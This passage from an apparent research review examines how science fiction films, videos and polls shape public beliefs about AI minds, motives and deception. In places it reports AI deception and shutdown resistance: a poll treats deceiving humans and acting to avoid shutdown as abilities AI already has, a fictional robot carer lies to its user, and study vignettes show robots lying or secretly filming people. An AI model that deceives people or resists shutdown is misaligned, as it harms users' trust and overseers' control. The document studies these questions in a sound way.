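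The survey also measured how immersed viewers felt in science fiction, to test whether this immersion, known as narrative transportation, explained the link. It appeared to explain the link with support for making other planets habitable, but not with support for copying minds. However, anyone who watched less than a few times a month automatically received an immersion score of zero. The score therefore partly measures how often people watch, making it difficult to separate immersion from viewing frequency.

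### Thinking the films are realistic

In the spring of 2020, Nader, Toprac and colleagues surveyed 1,222 people in the United States for *Public understanding of artificial intelligence through entertainment media* (2022). The sample was chosen to match the population in age, education and gender. They asked people where they got their information about AI and, separately, whether entertainment media portray it realistically.

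Where people got their information about AI made little difference. People who named entertainment as a source were a little more likely than others to say that AI could replace human jobs, but so were people who named the news. The same was true of surveillance. People who learned about AI from entertainment were no more likely than others to say that it could take over the world, although a common complaint about films is that they show this plot more than any other. Most people named more than one source, so few can have relied on films alone.

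The results for perceived realism were different. The table shows the percentage of people who held each belief, among those who found portrayals of AI realistic and those who found them unrealistic. The percentages come from Nader and colleagues' published counts.

| Belief | Found portrayals realistic | Found them unrealistic | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| I could have an affectionate relationship with an AI | 153 of 361 (42%) | 23 of 149 (15%) | 4.0 |
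| AI could take over the world | 108 of 455 (24%) | 33 of 175 (19%) | 1.3 |
| AI can replace human jobs | 247 of 455 (54%) | 120 of 175 (69%) | 0.5 |
| AI can run surveillance on people | 207 of 455 (45%) | 104 of 175 (59%) | 0.6 |
| I am optimistic about the future of AI | 300 of 362 (83%) | 77 of 121 (64%) | 2.8 |

Nader and colleagues write that people who found the portrayals realistic were nearly four times more likely to see themselves having an affectionate relationship with an AI. That figure is an odds ratio. A group's odds are the number who agreed divided by the number who disagreed. Among people who found the portrayals realistic, 153 agreed and 208 disagreed, so the odds were about 0.74. Among those who found them unrealistic, 23 agreed and 126 disagreed, so the odds were about 0.18. Dividing 0.74 by 0.18 gives roughly four. Most readers would take "four times more likely" as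 a comparison of the shares who agreed, but those were 42 percent and 15 percent, a ratio of only about 2.75.

The gap between the odds ratio and the ratio of percentages grows as a belief becomes more common. The odds ratio for optimism is 2.8, yet 83 percent is only 1.3 times as large as 64 percent. Both figures are correct, but "nearly three times more likely to be optimistic" is misleading because most people in both groups are optimistic.

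The shares for affection also leave out people who neither agreed nor disagreed that they could have such a relationship. Judging by the other rows, 455 people found the portrayals realistic and 175 did not. Including everyone in those groups lowers the shares to about 34 and 13 percent. The gap is still large, and it is the strongest result in any of these surveys.

Nader and colleagues suggest that people learn from the portrayals they find believable and ignore the others. This might explain why respondents who found films realistic were less likely to mention jobs and surveillance, since romance and apocalypse make better films, and people hear about unemployment and privacy in the news. Just over half of respondents rated *Black Mirror*, *Her* and *I, Robot* realistic, compared with 35 percent for the *Terminator* films and 29 percent for *The Matrix*. Viewers seem to find a story more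 believable when its machines are neither wholly good nor wholly bad.

However, perceived realism is hard to treat as a cause. To judge whether *Her* is realistic, a person must already have some idea of whether software could be a romantic partner, and someone who thinks it could will rate the film as more accurate. The two questions therefore partly measure the same belief, and the film may have played no part in forming it.

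Men, younger people, city dwellers and people with more education were also more open to a relationship with an AI. The comparison does not adjust for any of these differences, which could be part of the explanation. The general question about realism did not name a film, so one person may have agreed while thinking of Samantha and another while thinking of Skynet.

### A result that its own numbers do not support

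The published counts give only weak support for Nader and colleagues' claim that people who find films realistic are more likely to imagine "apocalyptic robots". They base the claim on the row about AI taking over the world, for which they print a p-value of 0.005, meaning that chance would produce such a result only about five times in a thousand. But the standard test on the four published counts gives a p-value of about 0.19, or nearly one time in five. If perceived realism made no difference, about 102 of the 455 people who found portrayals realistic would have chosen the takeover option. The actual number was 108, and researchers would not normally call a difference of six people a finding.

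The most likely explanation is that the published test included people who were neutral about realism, whom the table omits. In the whole survey, 228 people said AI could take over the world, but only 141 of them appear in the table. The other 87 must be among the roughly 590 people it omits. That is about 15 percent of the omitted group, a lower share than in either group shown. Including the omitted group in the test brings the p-value well below 0.01. This is consistent with the explanation, but the paper does not state whether the test included them.

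If so, the test detected a difference between people who had an opinion about realism and people who didn't. The neutral group was also less likely to say that AI could replace jobs or run surveillance, so its members may just have ticked fewer boxes. The takeover question let people tick as many answers as they liked, and Nader and colleagues say in their methods that they did not run this kind of test on such questions. The other four results in the table hold up when recalculated from the counts. The survey therefore supports a link between perceived realism and imagining affection for an AI, but gives little reason to think perceived realism makes people expect a robot apocalypse.

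A person can also find the films unrealistic and still believe AI could cause a catastrophe. In a focus group that Nader and colleagues held before the survey, only one participant thought a doomsday like the one in *The Terminator* was realistic, and that person expected it to look nothing like the film. They described an AI that is brilliant in one way and extremely stupid in another, and accidentally destroys everything while trying to improve some product. In the survey, this person might have called the portrayals unrealistic and still ticked the box for an AI takeover.

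### Why the surveys disagree

Much of the disagreement comes from who took part. People choose what they watch, and in several of these studies they also more or less chose to be in the sample. In an extreme case, Santos, Silva and colleagues (2023) recruited respondents for *A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* through online forums, including ones for science fiction and AI, and then through their own contacts. Of the 121 respondents, 113 said science fiction had influenced their views of AI, though only 16 said it had influenced them extremely. A high total is to be expected when people are recruited partly through science fiction forums. The sample was also highly educated, with at least 41 doctorates. The most favorable attitudes toward robots came from people at a film event and from older people who could all name a robot film, while the survey that found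 more fear used a national random sample.

The researchers also measured different things. Someone who has seen all 12 films on a list may have seen them 20 years ago, and someone who watches science fiction every night may watch only *Star Trek*. Asking how often people watch the genre groups friendly machines like R2-D2 with hostile ones like Skynet. If the two kinds push viewers in opposite directions, the average effect could be close to zero even though individual films matter. The outcomes ranged from nervousness about a household robot to support for public research funding, and there is no reason to expect a film to affect them all in the same way.

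Reverse causation is another problem, since people who already like robots may watch more films about them. Interviewing people twice reduces this problem, and the only study here that did so found no effect of viewing by itself. To settle whether perceived realism shapes beliefs, researchers would have to measure it first and then test whether it predicts later changes in the same people's views. Experiments would also help, although they usually cover a single evening of viewing rather than a lifetime.

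Finally, researchers collected most of this data before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The exceptions are the surveys about image generators and speculative technologies and the small forum survey. In the spring 2020 survey by Nader and colleagues, only 36 percent of respondents used a digital assistant at least weekly, and only 87 of the 1,222 thought AI could feel emotion. Many people now have long conversations with chatbots. This could weaken the influence of films, because people can judge from experience, as some of the Budapest students did. It could also make *Her* look more realistic than it did in 2020. If perceived realism matters as much as it seems to, the second effect could be more important.

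None of these surveys included a direct question about whether AI lies. The study by Banks came closest, by having people rate how sincere and ethical Ray seemed. Those who had come to like fictional robots rated it somewhat higher, though all they had seen of Ray was a short promotional video made by its manufacturer.

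## What changes when researchers show people a robot story?

Surveys can't easily separate the effect of robot films from the tastes of the people who choose them, so experimenters randomly assign what people see. Few have done this with fiction, and their results mostly go against the complaint that science fiction frightens people. After a story, people found robots easier to understand or less creepy. But the robots in those stories were helpful, and the complaint is about harmful ones.

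### A story before meeting an android

Japanese engineers developed Telenoid, a puppet-sized android with no mind of its own, in 2009. A hidden operator talks through it, and it copies the operator's facial movements. It looks only roughly human, which may make people uneasy. The roboticist Masahiro Mori suggested in 1970 that people like robots more the more humanlike the robots are, until the resemblance is close but imperfect. At that point the robot suddenly seems eerie and people like it less. Mori called this drop the uncanny valley.

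In *Tell Me Your Story, Robot*, Mara, Appel and colleagues tested whether a story could reduce this unease. They recruited 75 visitors, aged 17 to 68, at the Ars Electronica Center, a technology museum in Austria. None had met Telenoid before. The researchers randomly gave visitors a one-page science fiction story in which Telenoid helps two people talk to each other, a one-page leaflet covering the same features and uses, or nothing to read. Each visitor then sat on a sofa with the robot on their lap and chatted with it for five minutes. The robot's operator asked everyone the same questions, such as how they had travelled to the museum, and didn't know who had read what.

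Afterwards, visitors used 1-to-7 scales to rate how useful the robot was and how willing they would be to have one at home.

| What visitors read | Usefulness | Willingness to have one |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 5.24 | 3.95 |
| Leaflet | 4.50 | 2.74 |
| Nothing | 3.92 | 2.94 |

The reading material accounted for about 19 percent of the variation in usefulness ratings and 11 percent of the variation in willingness, which are large effects for one page of text. Even so, willingness among people who read the story averaged only 3.95, just below the middle of the scale. The leaflet did not increase willingness.

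In the same experiment, reported in *Science fiction reduces the eeriness of android robots* (Mara and Appel, 2015), visitors who had read the story found Telenoid less eerie than the other two groups did. They also saw it as more humanlike, and the two results were statistically linked. This is a little surprising, because in Mori's account resemblance to humans is what makes robots eerie. Mara and Appel think that a story helps people make sense of an unsettling machine. Perhaps visitors who had already met Telenoid as a character were less bothered by how nearly human it looked.

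Mara and colleagues write that the story beat both the leaflet and no text on usefulness and willingness, after a correction for multiple comparisons. Two of those four results look weaker when recalculated from the published averages. If the groups were equal in size, the corrected p-value is about 0.08 for story against leaflet on usefulness and about 0.06 for story against no text on willingness. Researchers usually require a value below 0.05. The story's advantages over no text on usefulness and over the leaflet on willingness remain significant. The story probably did help, but the evidence that it beat both alternatives on both measures is weaker than it first appears.

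Liking a robot also differs from trusting it. Savela, Turja and colleagues (2021), in *Media effects on the perceptions of robots*, combined surveys from Finland and the United States with a trust game involving 331 people. People who saw more of robots in the media tended to have a better general attitude toward them, but only factual media was associated with more trust.

### A film about a robot carer

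For *Meaning Through Fiction*, Appel, Krause and colleagues showed students a whole film, because most people meet fictional machines in films. *Robot and Frank* (2012) is about an ageing jewel thief with mild dementia and the humanlike robot that looks after him. The comparison film was *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2012), in which journalists investigate a man who is building a time machine. Both are science fiction, run for a little under an hour and a half and had the same audience rating online, but only *Robot and Frank* has a robot. Any difference between the groups should therefore come from the robot story and not from science fiction in general.

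After exclusions, the researchers had 56 students with an average age of 21. Of these, 29 were randomly assigned to watch *Robot and Frank* and 27 to watch the other film. They filled in a questionnaire straight afterwards and another online about 16 days later. The questionnaire measured three things, each on a scale from 1 to 5. Concept clarity was how clear an idea they had of what robot carers do. The self-concept link was how well such robots fitted with their own principles and outlook. Willingness was whether they could imagine using one, for themselves in old age or for a relative.

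Watching *Robot and Frank* gave students a clearer idea of robot carers, though not necessarily a more accurate one. The film raised concept clarity by 1.00 point, and the difference was still 0.97 after 16 days. This effect is large and unusually durable, but the questions made it easier to produce. One was whether students could name several chores that a robot might do for an elderly person, and they had just watched an 89-minute film in which a robot did such chores.

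Students who had seen the robot film scored only 0.16 points higher on willingness at first and 0.12 points higher later, and differences that small could easily be due to chance. With so few students, the first result is compatible with anything from a fall of about a third of a point to a rise of about two thirds.

Appel and colleagues nevertheless argue that the film increased willingness indirectly, in three steps. The film raised clarity by 1.00 point. Each extra point of clarity went with a 0.38-point stronger self-concept link, and each extra point on that link went with 0.79 points more willingness. Multiplying the three numbers gives the film's estimated indirect effect, 0.30. Its margin of error runs from 0.07 to 0.70, which excludes zero.

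The film added 0.30 points by one route but only 0.16 overall, so other routes must have had a negative effect. The film's direct effect, which passes through neither clarity nor the self-concept link, was 0.03, so the remaining routes must add up to about −0.17. Appel and colleagues suggest that a clearer idea of a new technology can also put people off. This is plausible, since a student who learns exactly what a robot would do for their grandmother might decide that they would rather visit her themselves.

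The evidence for the later steps in the chain is also weaker than for the first. The experiment randomized which film students saw, but not whether they felt that robots fitted their principles. Students who already liked the idea of robot carers might score high on both the self-concept link and willingness, whatever they had watched. The two scales also overlap, because students rated their reluctance to imagine robots supporting elderly people on one and whether they could imagine using a robot on the other. The experiment gives good evidence that a film can change what people think a robot is for, but hardly any evidence that it makes them more willing to use one.

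The students found the two films equally absorbing, at about 5.2 out of 7, and the results were much the same however absorbed they were. This counts against narrative transportation as the explanation here, although 56 people are too few to settle it.

Frank's robot also tells him a small lie. To persuade him to cooperate, it says that its memory will be wiped if his health doesn't improve, and it later admits that it said this only to get him to look after himself. The questionnaire covered chores, principles and willingness, but not honesty, so we don't know whether the students expected real robot carers to tell similar lies.

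### Good robots and bad robots

Appel and colleagues accept that a film about a dangerous machine, built by people who should have known better, might have had a less favourable effect. In *Valenced media effects on robot-related attitudes and mental models*, Stein and Banks (2023) compared positive and negative portrayals of robots to see whether they change people's opinions of robots. They treated these portrayals as parasocial contact, which means getting to know members of an unfamiliar group only through media.

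The portrayals made small differences to people's mental models and to desired social distance, meaning how close to their own lives they would let a humanoid robot come. Many of their other beliefs and attitudes did not change. This would be expected if a mental model is a network with many links, as Banks proposed in earlier work. A new character may strengthen a few links, but everything else a person has seen also shapes the network.

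Research on human groups suggests what "small" might mean. Schiappa (2023), in *The Parasocial Contact Hypothesis*, summarises an analysis of 79 studies. Positive media contact with a group was correlated with less prejudice (0.23), and negative contact with more (0.31), accounting for about 5 and 10 percent of the variation. If people respond to robots in the same way, one villain could harm their reputation slightly more than one hero improves it. According to Schiappa, prejudice falls most when viewers like or trust a character, learn something new about the group and watch someone like themselves getting along with a member of it. *Robot and Frank* meets all these conditions, so it is close to an ideal case for improving attitudes and a poor guide to how *The Terminator* affects viewers.

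For a villain to have this effect, people must generalise from one machine to others. *The AI Double Standard* (2024) reports two online experiments, and its subtitle, "Humans Judge All AIs for the Actions of One", gives the main conclusion. Each participant read a short description of something either an AI or a human assistant had done at work, then gave their views on that assistant and on the group it belonged to. These descriptions were much shorter than a film, but HAL could damage the reputation of other computers in the same way.

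Far-fetched stories may have less influence, however. Appel and colleagues describe experiments by the psychologist David Rapp and others, in which people read a story and then answered questions about the real world. Readers used information from fantastic stories in their answers, but less than they used information from stories in everyday settings. A story about a robot that cooks for a forgetful old man may therefore influence people more than one about an armed robot from the future. This would also fit the survey's link between finding AI films realistic and imagining affection for an AI.

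### Real robots on YouTube

Some of the most widely watched robot videos show real machines. Boston Dynamics, an American robotics company, became famous for clips of its robots opening doors and keeping their balance while engineers shove them. In *I saw it on YouTube!* (2020), Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel showed 160 adults one clip each, lasting between 46 seconds and about two and a half minutes. Most saw either the humanoid robot Atlas or the doglike robot Spot. Half of these clips showed the robot's abilities, and the other half showed a human mistreating it, for example by hitting it with a hockey stick. A comparison group of about 30 people watched a Roomba vacuum cleaner.

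People thought Spot was more conscious when nobody was hurting it, and more conscious than Atlas in the same situation. The researchers had expected people to see more of a mind in a robot that someone was hurting, as earlier studies had found. Küster and colleagues think the result came about because Spot opened a door, which people don't expect of a dog-shaped machine. A robot's abilities seem to have mattered more than whether it looked human. Kind treatment may also affect how people see a robot. In *We perceive a mind in a robot when we help it*, participants who imagined people treating a robot well were more willing to believe that it could feel pleasure.

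Sympathy followed a different pattern. People thought Atlas deserved more compassion and protection after they saw someone hurt it. They also thought it deserved more than Spot did when Spot was hurt, but they did not think Atlas was more conscious. The differences were modest, accounting for around 5 percent of the variation. They suggest that a viewer can feel sorry for a machine without believing it is conscious.

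Küster and colleagues also asked about robots and AI in general. On a nine-point scale of discomfort with robots, people averaged 4.64 after watching Spot, 4.22 after Atlas and 3.13 after the Roomba. But those who watched Spot or Atlas were also more hopeful about AI. On a seven-point scale of hopes, such as better health and easier work, the averages were 5.49 after Spot, 5.31 after Atlas and 4.85 after the Roomba. Worries about AI didn't differ reliably when the researchers combined them into one score. When they compared each worry separately, worry about jobs was clearly higher after the Boston Dynamics clips, while the differences in worry about losing control of AI and about military killing fell just short of statistical significance.

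So the clips made people more uneasy and more optimistic at once, much as frequent science fiction viewers were both keener on AI art and more worried about artists. An impressive machine seems to raise the stakes in both directions. A critic who measured only discomfort would conclude that the videos frighten people, and a marketing department that measured only hopes would order more of them. (Marketing is not foolproof either. Neve (2022), in *How to Help Robots Take Over the World (in a Good Way)*, tried promotional videos of the robot Pepper and got mixed results from a sceptical audience.)

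Most people in these studies never saw the robot they were judging in person, which may matter less than it seems. In *User Responses to a Humanoid Robot Observed in Real Life, Virtual Reality*, Mara, Stein and colleagues (2021) had 119 people watch the same four-minute conversation between an actor and a robot called Roboy. Some watched it live, and others watched it through a virtual reality headset or on a 3D or ordinary screen. The format made no reliable difference to how eerie or likable they found Roboy, or to whether they would buy one. The sample was large enough to detect only fairly big differences, but the result gives some support for using clips instead of live robots when people are only watching.

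### What people hear about chatbots

Earlier experiments involved a robot carer, a remote-controlled puppet and a mechanical dog, which have little in common with ChatGPT. Recent experiments have used language models, but those closest to testing beliefs about motives use explanations instead of stories. In November 2024, for *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) recruited 470 American adults without specialist knowledge of computing. About a quarter watched no video. The others watched one of three videos, each under five minutes long, with the same narrator, introduction and conclusion. One explained how language models work, another presented them as tools for particular tasks, and the third presented them as possible companions with intentions of their own.

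Everyone then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. People who had seen the short companion video gave higher ratings than every other group. A second study with 604 people nine months later, when the public had more experience of chatbots, found the same effect.

The mechanical and tool explanations did not lower those ratings, although they did affect other opinions, such as how people felt about the models overall. It may be easier to persuade people that a model has a mind than that it doesn't. Or perhaps people who had watched nothing already rated many of the capacities so low that the ratings could hardly fall further.

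The companion video resembles *Her*, but its narrator tells viewers that chatbots may have intentions in the real world. Viewers of the film know that someone wrote Samantha's lines. They may discount what they see for that reason, or they may be too absorbed to question it. Researchers could test this by showing the video to one group and the film to another, then asking both about the same 40 capacities.

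Pat Pataranutaporn, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, changed what people believed about a chatbot's motives. According to Scientific American, everyone in the experiment talked to the same program. Those who expected it to be caring had a more positive experience, while those who thought it had bad intentions described a negative one. Pataranutaporn compares this to the placebo effect.

Someone interviewed alongside Pataranutaporn in ASU News' *Friend or foe?* complains that stories about killer robots and superintelligence don't describe what today's systems do. Vicsek and Pinter cite Pataranutaporn's work among sources for the view that science fiction's negative portrayals have a strong, direct influence on the public. The experiment supports only half of that argument. It suggests that beliefs about a chatbot's motives affect how people experience it, but those beliefs came from a statement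 by the researchers. It doesn't show whether a film can create the same belief, or whether that belief would last until the viewer next opens a chatbot.

The idea that a robot has a mind can make people view it more or less favourably. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment with two videos, one arguing that robots could have conscious minds and one arguing that they could not. People who saw the first were more comfortable with robots and more likely to choose a pro-robot organisation for a donation, even though viewers found the speaker in the second more convincing. But *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots* cites research in which sophisticated mental abilities made robots less likable. People's reactions probably depend on whether they imagine a conscious robot as a friend or a rival.

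### One evening against a lifetime of films

None of this refutes cultivation theory, which is about the effect of hundreds of stories over many years. The students who watched *Safety Not Guaranteed* had also grown up with fictional robots, and random assignment should have spread the *Terminator* fans fairly evenly between the two screenings. So the experiment measured the effect of one more film, which may be very small for someone who got their whole idea of robots from fifty earlier ones.

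The experiments were also small. An experiment would need roughly 650 people to have a good chance of detecting an effect as large as cultivation studies typically find. Appel and colleagues had 56, and the Telenoid analysis covered 72, so we can't learn much from either about whether stories have modest effects.

The participants were also unusual. Some were students in their early twenties, for whom care in old age is a distant concern, and others had chosen to visit a technology museum. Both groups might be more open to a new robot than the people most likely to need one. Of the experiments that used stories or clips and whose timing is clear, only the one by Appel and colleagues checked whether any effects lasted, and it stopped after about two weeks.

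It is also uncertain how well the findings apply to chatbots. Eeriness depends partly on a face, and most chatbots don't have one. A more important difference is that a chatbot responds to its user. Banks (2026), in *Ghosting the Machine*, objects to calling people's relations with chatbots parasocial, because that word describes a one-sided, partly imagined relationship with a character. A chatbot's user can compare its answers with what films led them to expect, which a viewer can't do with Frank's robot. That could quickly weaken a belief from fiction, unless the chatbot talks so much like Samantha that it confirms the belief.

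The biggest gap in this research concerns motives and lying. Mara and Appel asked about eeriness and usefulness, Appel and colleagues about clarity and willingness, and Küster and colleagues about consciousness, compassion, hopes and fears. Other researchers have used images of menacing film AIs and descriptions of "killer robots", but mainly to study support for policy. To test the effect on motives and lying directly, researchers could show people *Ex Machina*, *Robot and Frank* or a film without robots, wait a few weeks and then have them use a chatbot that gets a fact wrong. They could then ask participants whether the chatbot had made a mistake or lied.

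## Do people expect AI to have its own motives and to deceive them?

If a chatbot tells someone that a museum is open on Mondays and they arrive to find the doors locked, they might think that the chatbot wanted something, that it lied, or that it was wrong. People can hold any of these beliefs without the others. A machine could have goals and pursue them honestly, as WALL-E mostly does, and a language model can produce false statements without any intent to mislead.

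Recent polls suggest that many Americans see intentions in their AI assistant and that nearly half know AI can deceive people. Most misunderstand how a chatbot produces its answers, which makes its mistakes hard to interpret. Fiction's role in shaping these beliefs is much less clear.

### Intentions and outcomes

The polling company Verasight asked about motives most directly, with a September 2025 poll on the extent to which people believed that their main AI assistant "has intentions". According to *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, 37 percent said it probably or definitely did, 47 percent said it probably or definitely did not, and 16 percent were not sure.

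Verasight presents this as the view of Americans in general, but only 353 of the survey's 1,519 respondents answered the question. Verasight's *Most Americans who use AI for mental health feel little attachment* reports on another question from the same survey, which was also answered by 353 people, and says these respondents use AI for mental health. If these were the same people, the 37 percent applies only to people who use AI this way, and they may be more likely than others to see intentions in a chatbot. The sample is also too small to establish which view is more common. Given the published margin of error, the two answers would have to differ by about 12 points to establish that, and they differ by 10.

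The word "intentions" is also vague, since someone who says a chatbot intends to help may mean only that its makers designed it to help. People interviewed in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* often talked about what chatbots "know" or "think" because they had no other words for what the programs do.

Most polls are about what AI might do to people, not what it wants. Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* reports a survey of 1,509 US adults from July and August 2025, in which 41 percent were very or extremely concerned about "AI dominating humans", 28 percent were somewhat concerned and 25 percent were not concerned at all. Android Central reports an October 2025 Yahoo/YouGov poll of 1,770 adults, most of whom thought AI would surpass ordinary human abilities and might one day destroy us. But an AI could destroy humanity without wanting to,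 like the brilliant but stupid one that a member of Nader and colleagues' focus group imagined.

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 US adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025 for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Sixty-four percent said that systems "pursuing their goals in harmful ways" would be a good reason not to develop AI as capable as human experts. However, the pollsters had just told them that such AI could "independently pursue complex goals", so we don't know whether they would have thought of goals themselves. Almost as many people said the same about concentrated wealth and power (63 percent) and mass unemployment (61 percent), which looks more like general wariness of AI than a particular fear of its goals.

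### Eight statements about the future

The British survey by Cave and colleagues gives an idea of what people expected before ChatGPT. They invited an online panel of more than 20,000 people and weighted the answers of the 1,078 who completed the survey to match the UK population. Those who had heard of AI saw eight statements, one for each of the hopes and fears that Cave and Dihal had found in fiction and other writing. For each, they said whether they had come across the idea in the media or in conversation, and rated on 10-point scales how concerned or excited it made them and how likely it was to come true. The table's percentages for feelings and likelihood count only the three lowest and three highest scores.

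| What AI might do | Had heard it | Concerned | Excited | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace people in jobs and relationships | 55% | 51% | 8% | 35% | 12% |
| Make daily life easier | 53% | 13% | 29% | 48% | 5% |
| Make computers more powerful than us | 44% | 45% | 7% | 30% | 16% |
| Strengthen the military with smarter weapons | 30% | 34% | 17% | 42% | 7% |
| Make us prefer AI to human company | 20% | 51% | 8% | 18% | 25% |
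| Let us live forever | 19% | 21% | 25% | 19% | 28% |
| Become the perfect friend | 16% | 30% | 11% | 18% | 26% |
| Make us more machine than human | 13% | 38% | 8% | 12% | 30% |

The statement about powerful computers, which represents the uprising story, was the third best known. Cave and colleagues write that most respondents thought it likely to come true, but by their own figures only 30 percent called it likely, while 16 percent called it unlikely and more than half gave a score in between.

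The name "uprising" implies that the machines want to rebel, but the statement mentions only power, and a computer could become more powerful than people without wanting anything. The survey therefore shows that many people were familiar with the idea of computers overpowering people and disliked it, but it does not show whether they expected machines to have motives.

More surprisingly, nearly three times as many people were concerned as were excited by the statement about the perfect friend, who is always there to listen. The comments people wrote in the survey suggest they worried that machines would replace other people, though some may also have doubted the friend's sincerity, as *Ex Machina* gives viewers reason to do.

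### Believing that AI can deceive

The firm Bryson Gillette asked respondents whether AI already had each of 16 abilities, would gain it within a certain number of years, or never would. It counts deceiving humans among the abilities AI already has, and just under half of respondents agreed. Fewer knew that AI can act to prevent people from shutting it down. Many more recognised that it can recommend films or translate correctly. After decades of films about HAL and Skynet, one might have expected more people to assume that AI can deceive humans and resist being shut down.

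Someone who says that AI can deceive people may not believe that it has a motive to. They may be thinking of a fake video that a swindler made with AI, in which case the motive is the swindler's. None of these polls included a question about whether AI would deceive people to reach its own goals, as Ava does.

The poll grouped people by how many of the 16 abilities they judged correctly. Of those with high scores, 72 percent saw harmful pursuit of goals as a good reason not to develop expert-level AI, compared with 56 percent of those with low scores. Bryson Gillette concludes that people who know more about AI recognise its risks more readily. But believing that AI can deceive people or resist shutdown raises a person's score, so the gap partly reflects greater concern among people who already believe AI can do such things.

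### Wrong without meaning to be

Far fewer people have a clear idea of how a machine could say something false by accident. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses a survey that asked Americans what AI does when it answers a question. Only 28 percent chose the correct answer, that it guesses the next words from patterns it has learned. Forty-five percent thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21 percent thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6 percent thought a person in the background wrote each answer.

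Each of these ideas leads to a different explanation for the museum's locked doors. People who think the chatbot looks things up would conclude that someone entered the wrong opening hours. People who think it reads from a script would conclude that the scriptwriter made a mistake or lied. Only people who know that it predicts words can easily see how it could produce a false sentence that nobody wrote and no record contains. The survey didn't ask about intent, though, and people who think the chatbot uses a database may still assume that its errors are unintentional.

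### Can a robot lie?

In philosophy, a typical lie is a false statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A chatbot's mistake meets only the first condition. In *Can a Robot Lie?*, Kneer (2021) tested whether people would apply all three conditions to a machine.

In the experiment, 333 people in the United States, recruited online, each read a short story about Ken, a hotel receptionist. A guest asks to see the manager, who is doing paperwork in her office and doesn't want to be disturbed, so Ken replies that she is not in the hotel. For some readers Ken was an experienced employee, and for others an advanced robot that "can take its own decision". In another version of each story, the manager had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was accidentally true.

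When the statement was false, 92 percent said that Ken had lied, whether he was a human or a robot, and participants blamed the robot as much as the human. When the statement was accidentally true, 75 percent said the human had lied and 64 percent said the robot had, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap was wider on intent. Kneer's regression results imply that about 97 percent thought the human intended to deceive the guest, compared with 78 percent for the robot. When the statement was false, the figures were about 83 percent for the human and 85 percent for the robot.

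So most people are willing to call a machine a liar in the full sense of the word. But they learn what Ken knows and thinks from the story, much as viewers learn from a film that Ava has a plan. People using a real chatbot have to work out for themselves whether it knows the truth. The experiment shows how people judge a robot that has knowledge and makes decisions, but not how many of them think ChatGPT is such a machine.

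People don't always credit machines with intentions. In another experiment Kneer describes, people accepted a machine's painting as art but would not say the machine had wanted to paint it. Kneer worries that blaming robots could make people more lenient towards humans who use them to deceive, for instance in marketing or political smear campaigns. Participants could judge only Ken, so they could not say that the hotel had lied through him.

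### Lies that people accept

In *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors*, Rosero, Dula and colleagues (2024) asked 498 people about three kinds of robot deception. Each person read one story.

| Story | What the robot misrepresents | Approval (−100 to 100) | Deceptiveness (0 to 100) | Called it deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A care robot tells a woman with Alzheimer's that her dead husband will be home soon | A fact about the world | 22.7 | 62.4 | 55% |
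| A cleaning robot films a guest in a holiday rental without telling them | An ability it has | −74.6 | 78.3 | 73% |
| A robot shop worker that has no feelings says it will be sore tomorrow | A feeling it lacks | −39.3 | 60.4 | 55% |

On average, people approved only of the care robot, which told an outright lie about the world. They found it about as deceptive as the shop robot but saw a better excuse for its lie. When the researchers asked how they would justify the lie, 64 people mentioned preventing harm, 34 mentioned sparing the woman's feelings, and only 10 said it could not be justified. For the filming robot, 58 of 161 people said the deception could not be justified, though 23 suggested it might be recording for safety, as there had been burglaries in the area.

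Forty-four people explained the shop robot's complaints as an attempt to bond with its colleagues, a fairly humanlike motive. Another 46 pointed to its programming or said that a robot cannot deceive. People gave that kind of answer less often about the other two robots.

The researchers also asked whether anyone else in the story had been deceptive. In the filming story, 111 people named the owner or manager of the house and only 16 named the robot's programmer or creator, although the paper's abstract says people traced this deception to the designers. In each of the other two stories, about three quarters of people named no one else.

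Rosero and colleagues used only one story for each kind of deception, and the stories differ in other ways. People would also be outraged if a human secretly filmed a guest, so the low approval for the filming robot may have more to do with privacy than with robots hiding their abilities. The care robot lies to a woman with Alzheimer's, who would draw sympathy whoever answered her. People also forgive doctors and relatives for such lies, so they would not need films to teach them to forgive a robot, even though the lie resembles the one that Frank's robot tells to get him to look after himself.

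### The machine with nothing to gain

The machine heuristic is the opposite expectation, a rule of thumb that machines are more objective, accurate and honest than people. In an experiment published in 2019, S. Shyam Sundar and Jinyoung Kim had 160 people book a flight through either an automated agent or a human one. Participants were more willing to give their credit card details to the automated agent. Those who believed more strongly in the heuristic were more willing than others to share their details with the automated agent, but no more willing to share them with the human.

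In *Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI*, Banks explains that such shortcuts work when a cue triggers a rule that produces a quick judgement in place of a careful one. For example, a neat answer that appears in two seconds might remind someone that they are dealing with a computer, and they then assume the answer is accurate because a machine seems impartial and seems to have nothing to gain from lying.

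Banks tested a different shortcut, in which people judge a robot's mind, morality and trustworthiness all at once. In the first study, 422 Americans watched a video of the humanoid robot Ray. Those who thought it had more of a mind tended to find it more trustworthy, although these judgments were no longer reliably linked when people met the robot in person. People may therefore trust some machines because they seem to have no mind and others because they seem to have a kind mind. If so, someone who sees a mind in a chatbot won't necessarily expect it to lie.

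Polls give little support to the machine heuristic as a general opinion. Gallup found that Americans in 2026 still thought AI performed worse than people at every task it had also asked about in 2023, though the gap had narrowed for several, including driving and medical advice. In March, Quinnipiac University (2026) asked how people would want medical scans read if AI had proved more accurate than humans. Only 3 percent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 81 percent wanted a human involved as well. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 58 percent said they trusted AI not much or not at all, and 35 percent trusted it at least a fair amount.

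People who say they distrust AI still use it to find things out. In the Quinnipiac poll, 76 percent said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and 51 percent had used it for research. These figures add up to 127 percent, so at least 27 percent of respondents are in both groups. Some of them no doubt check what they read, but others may simply believe it, and we can't tell from the poll how many do.

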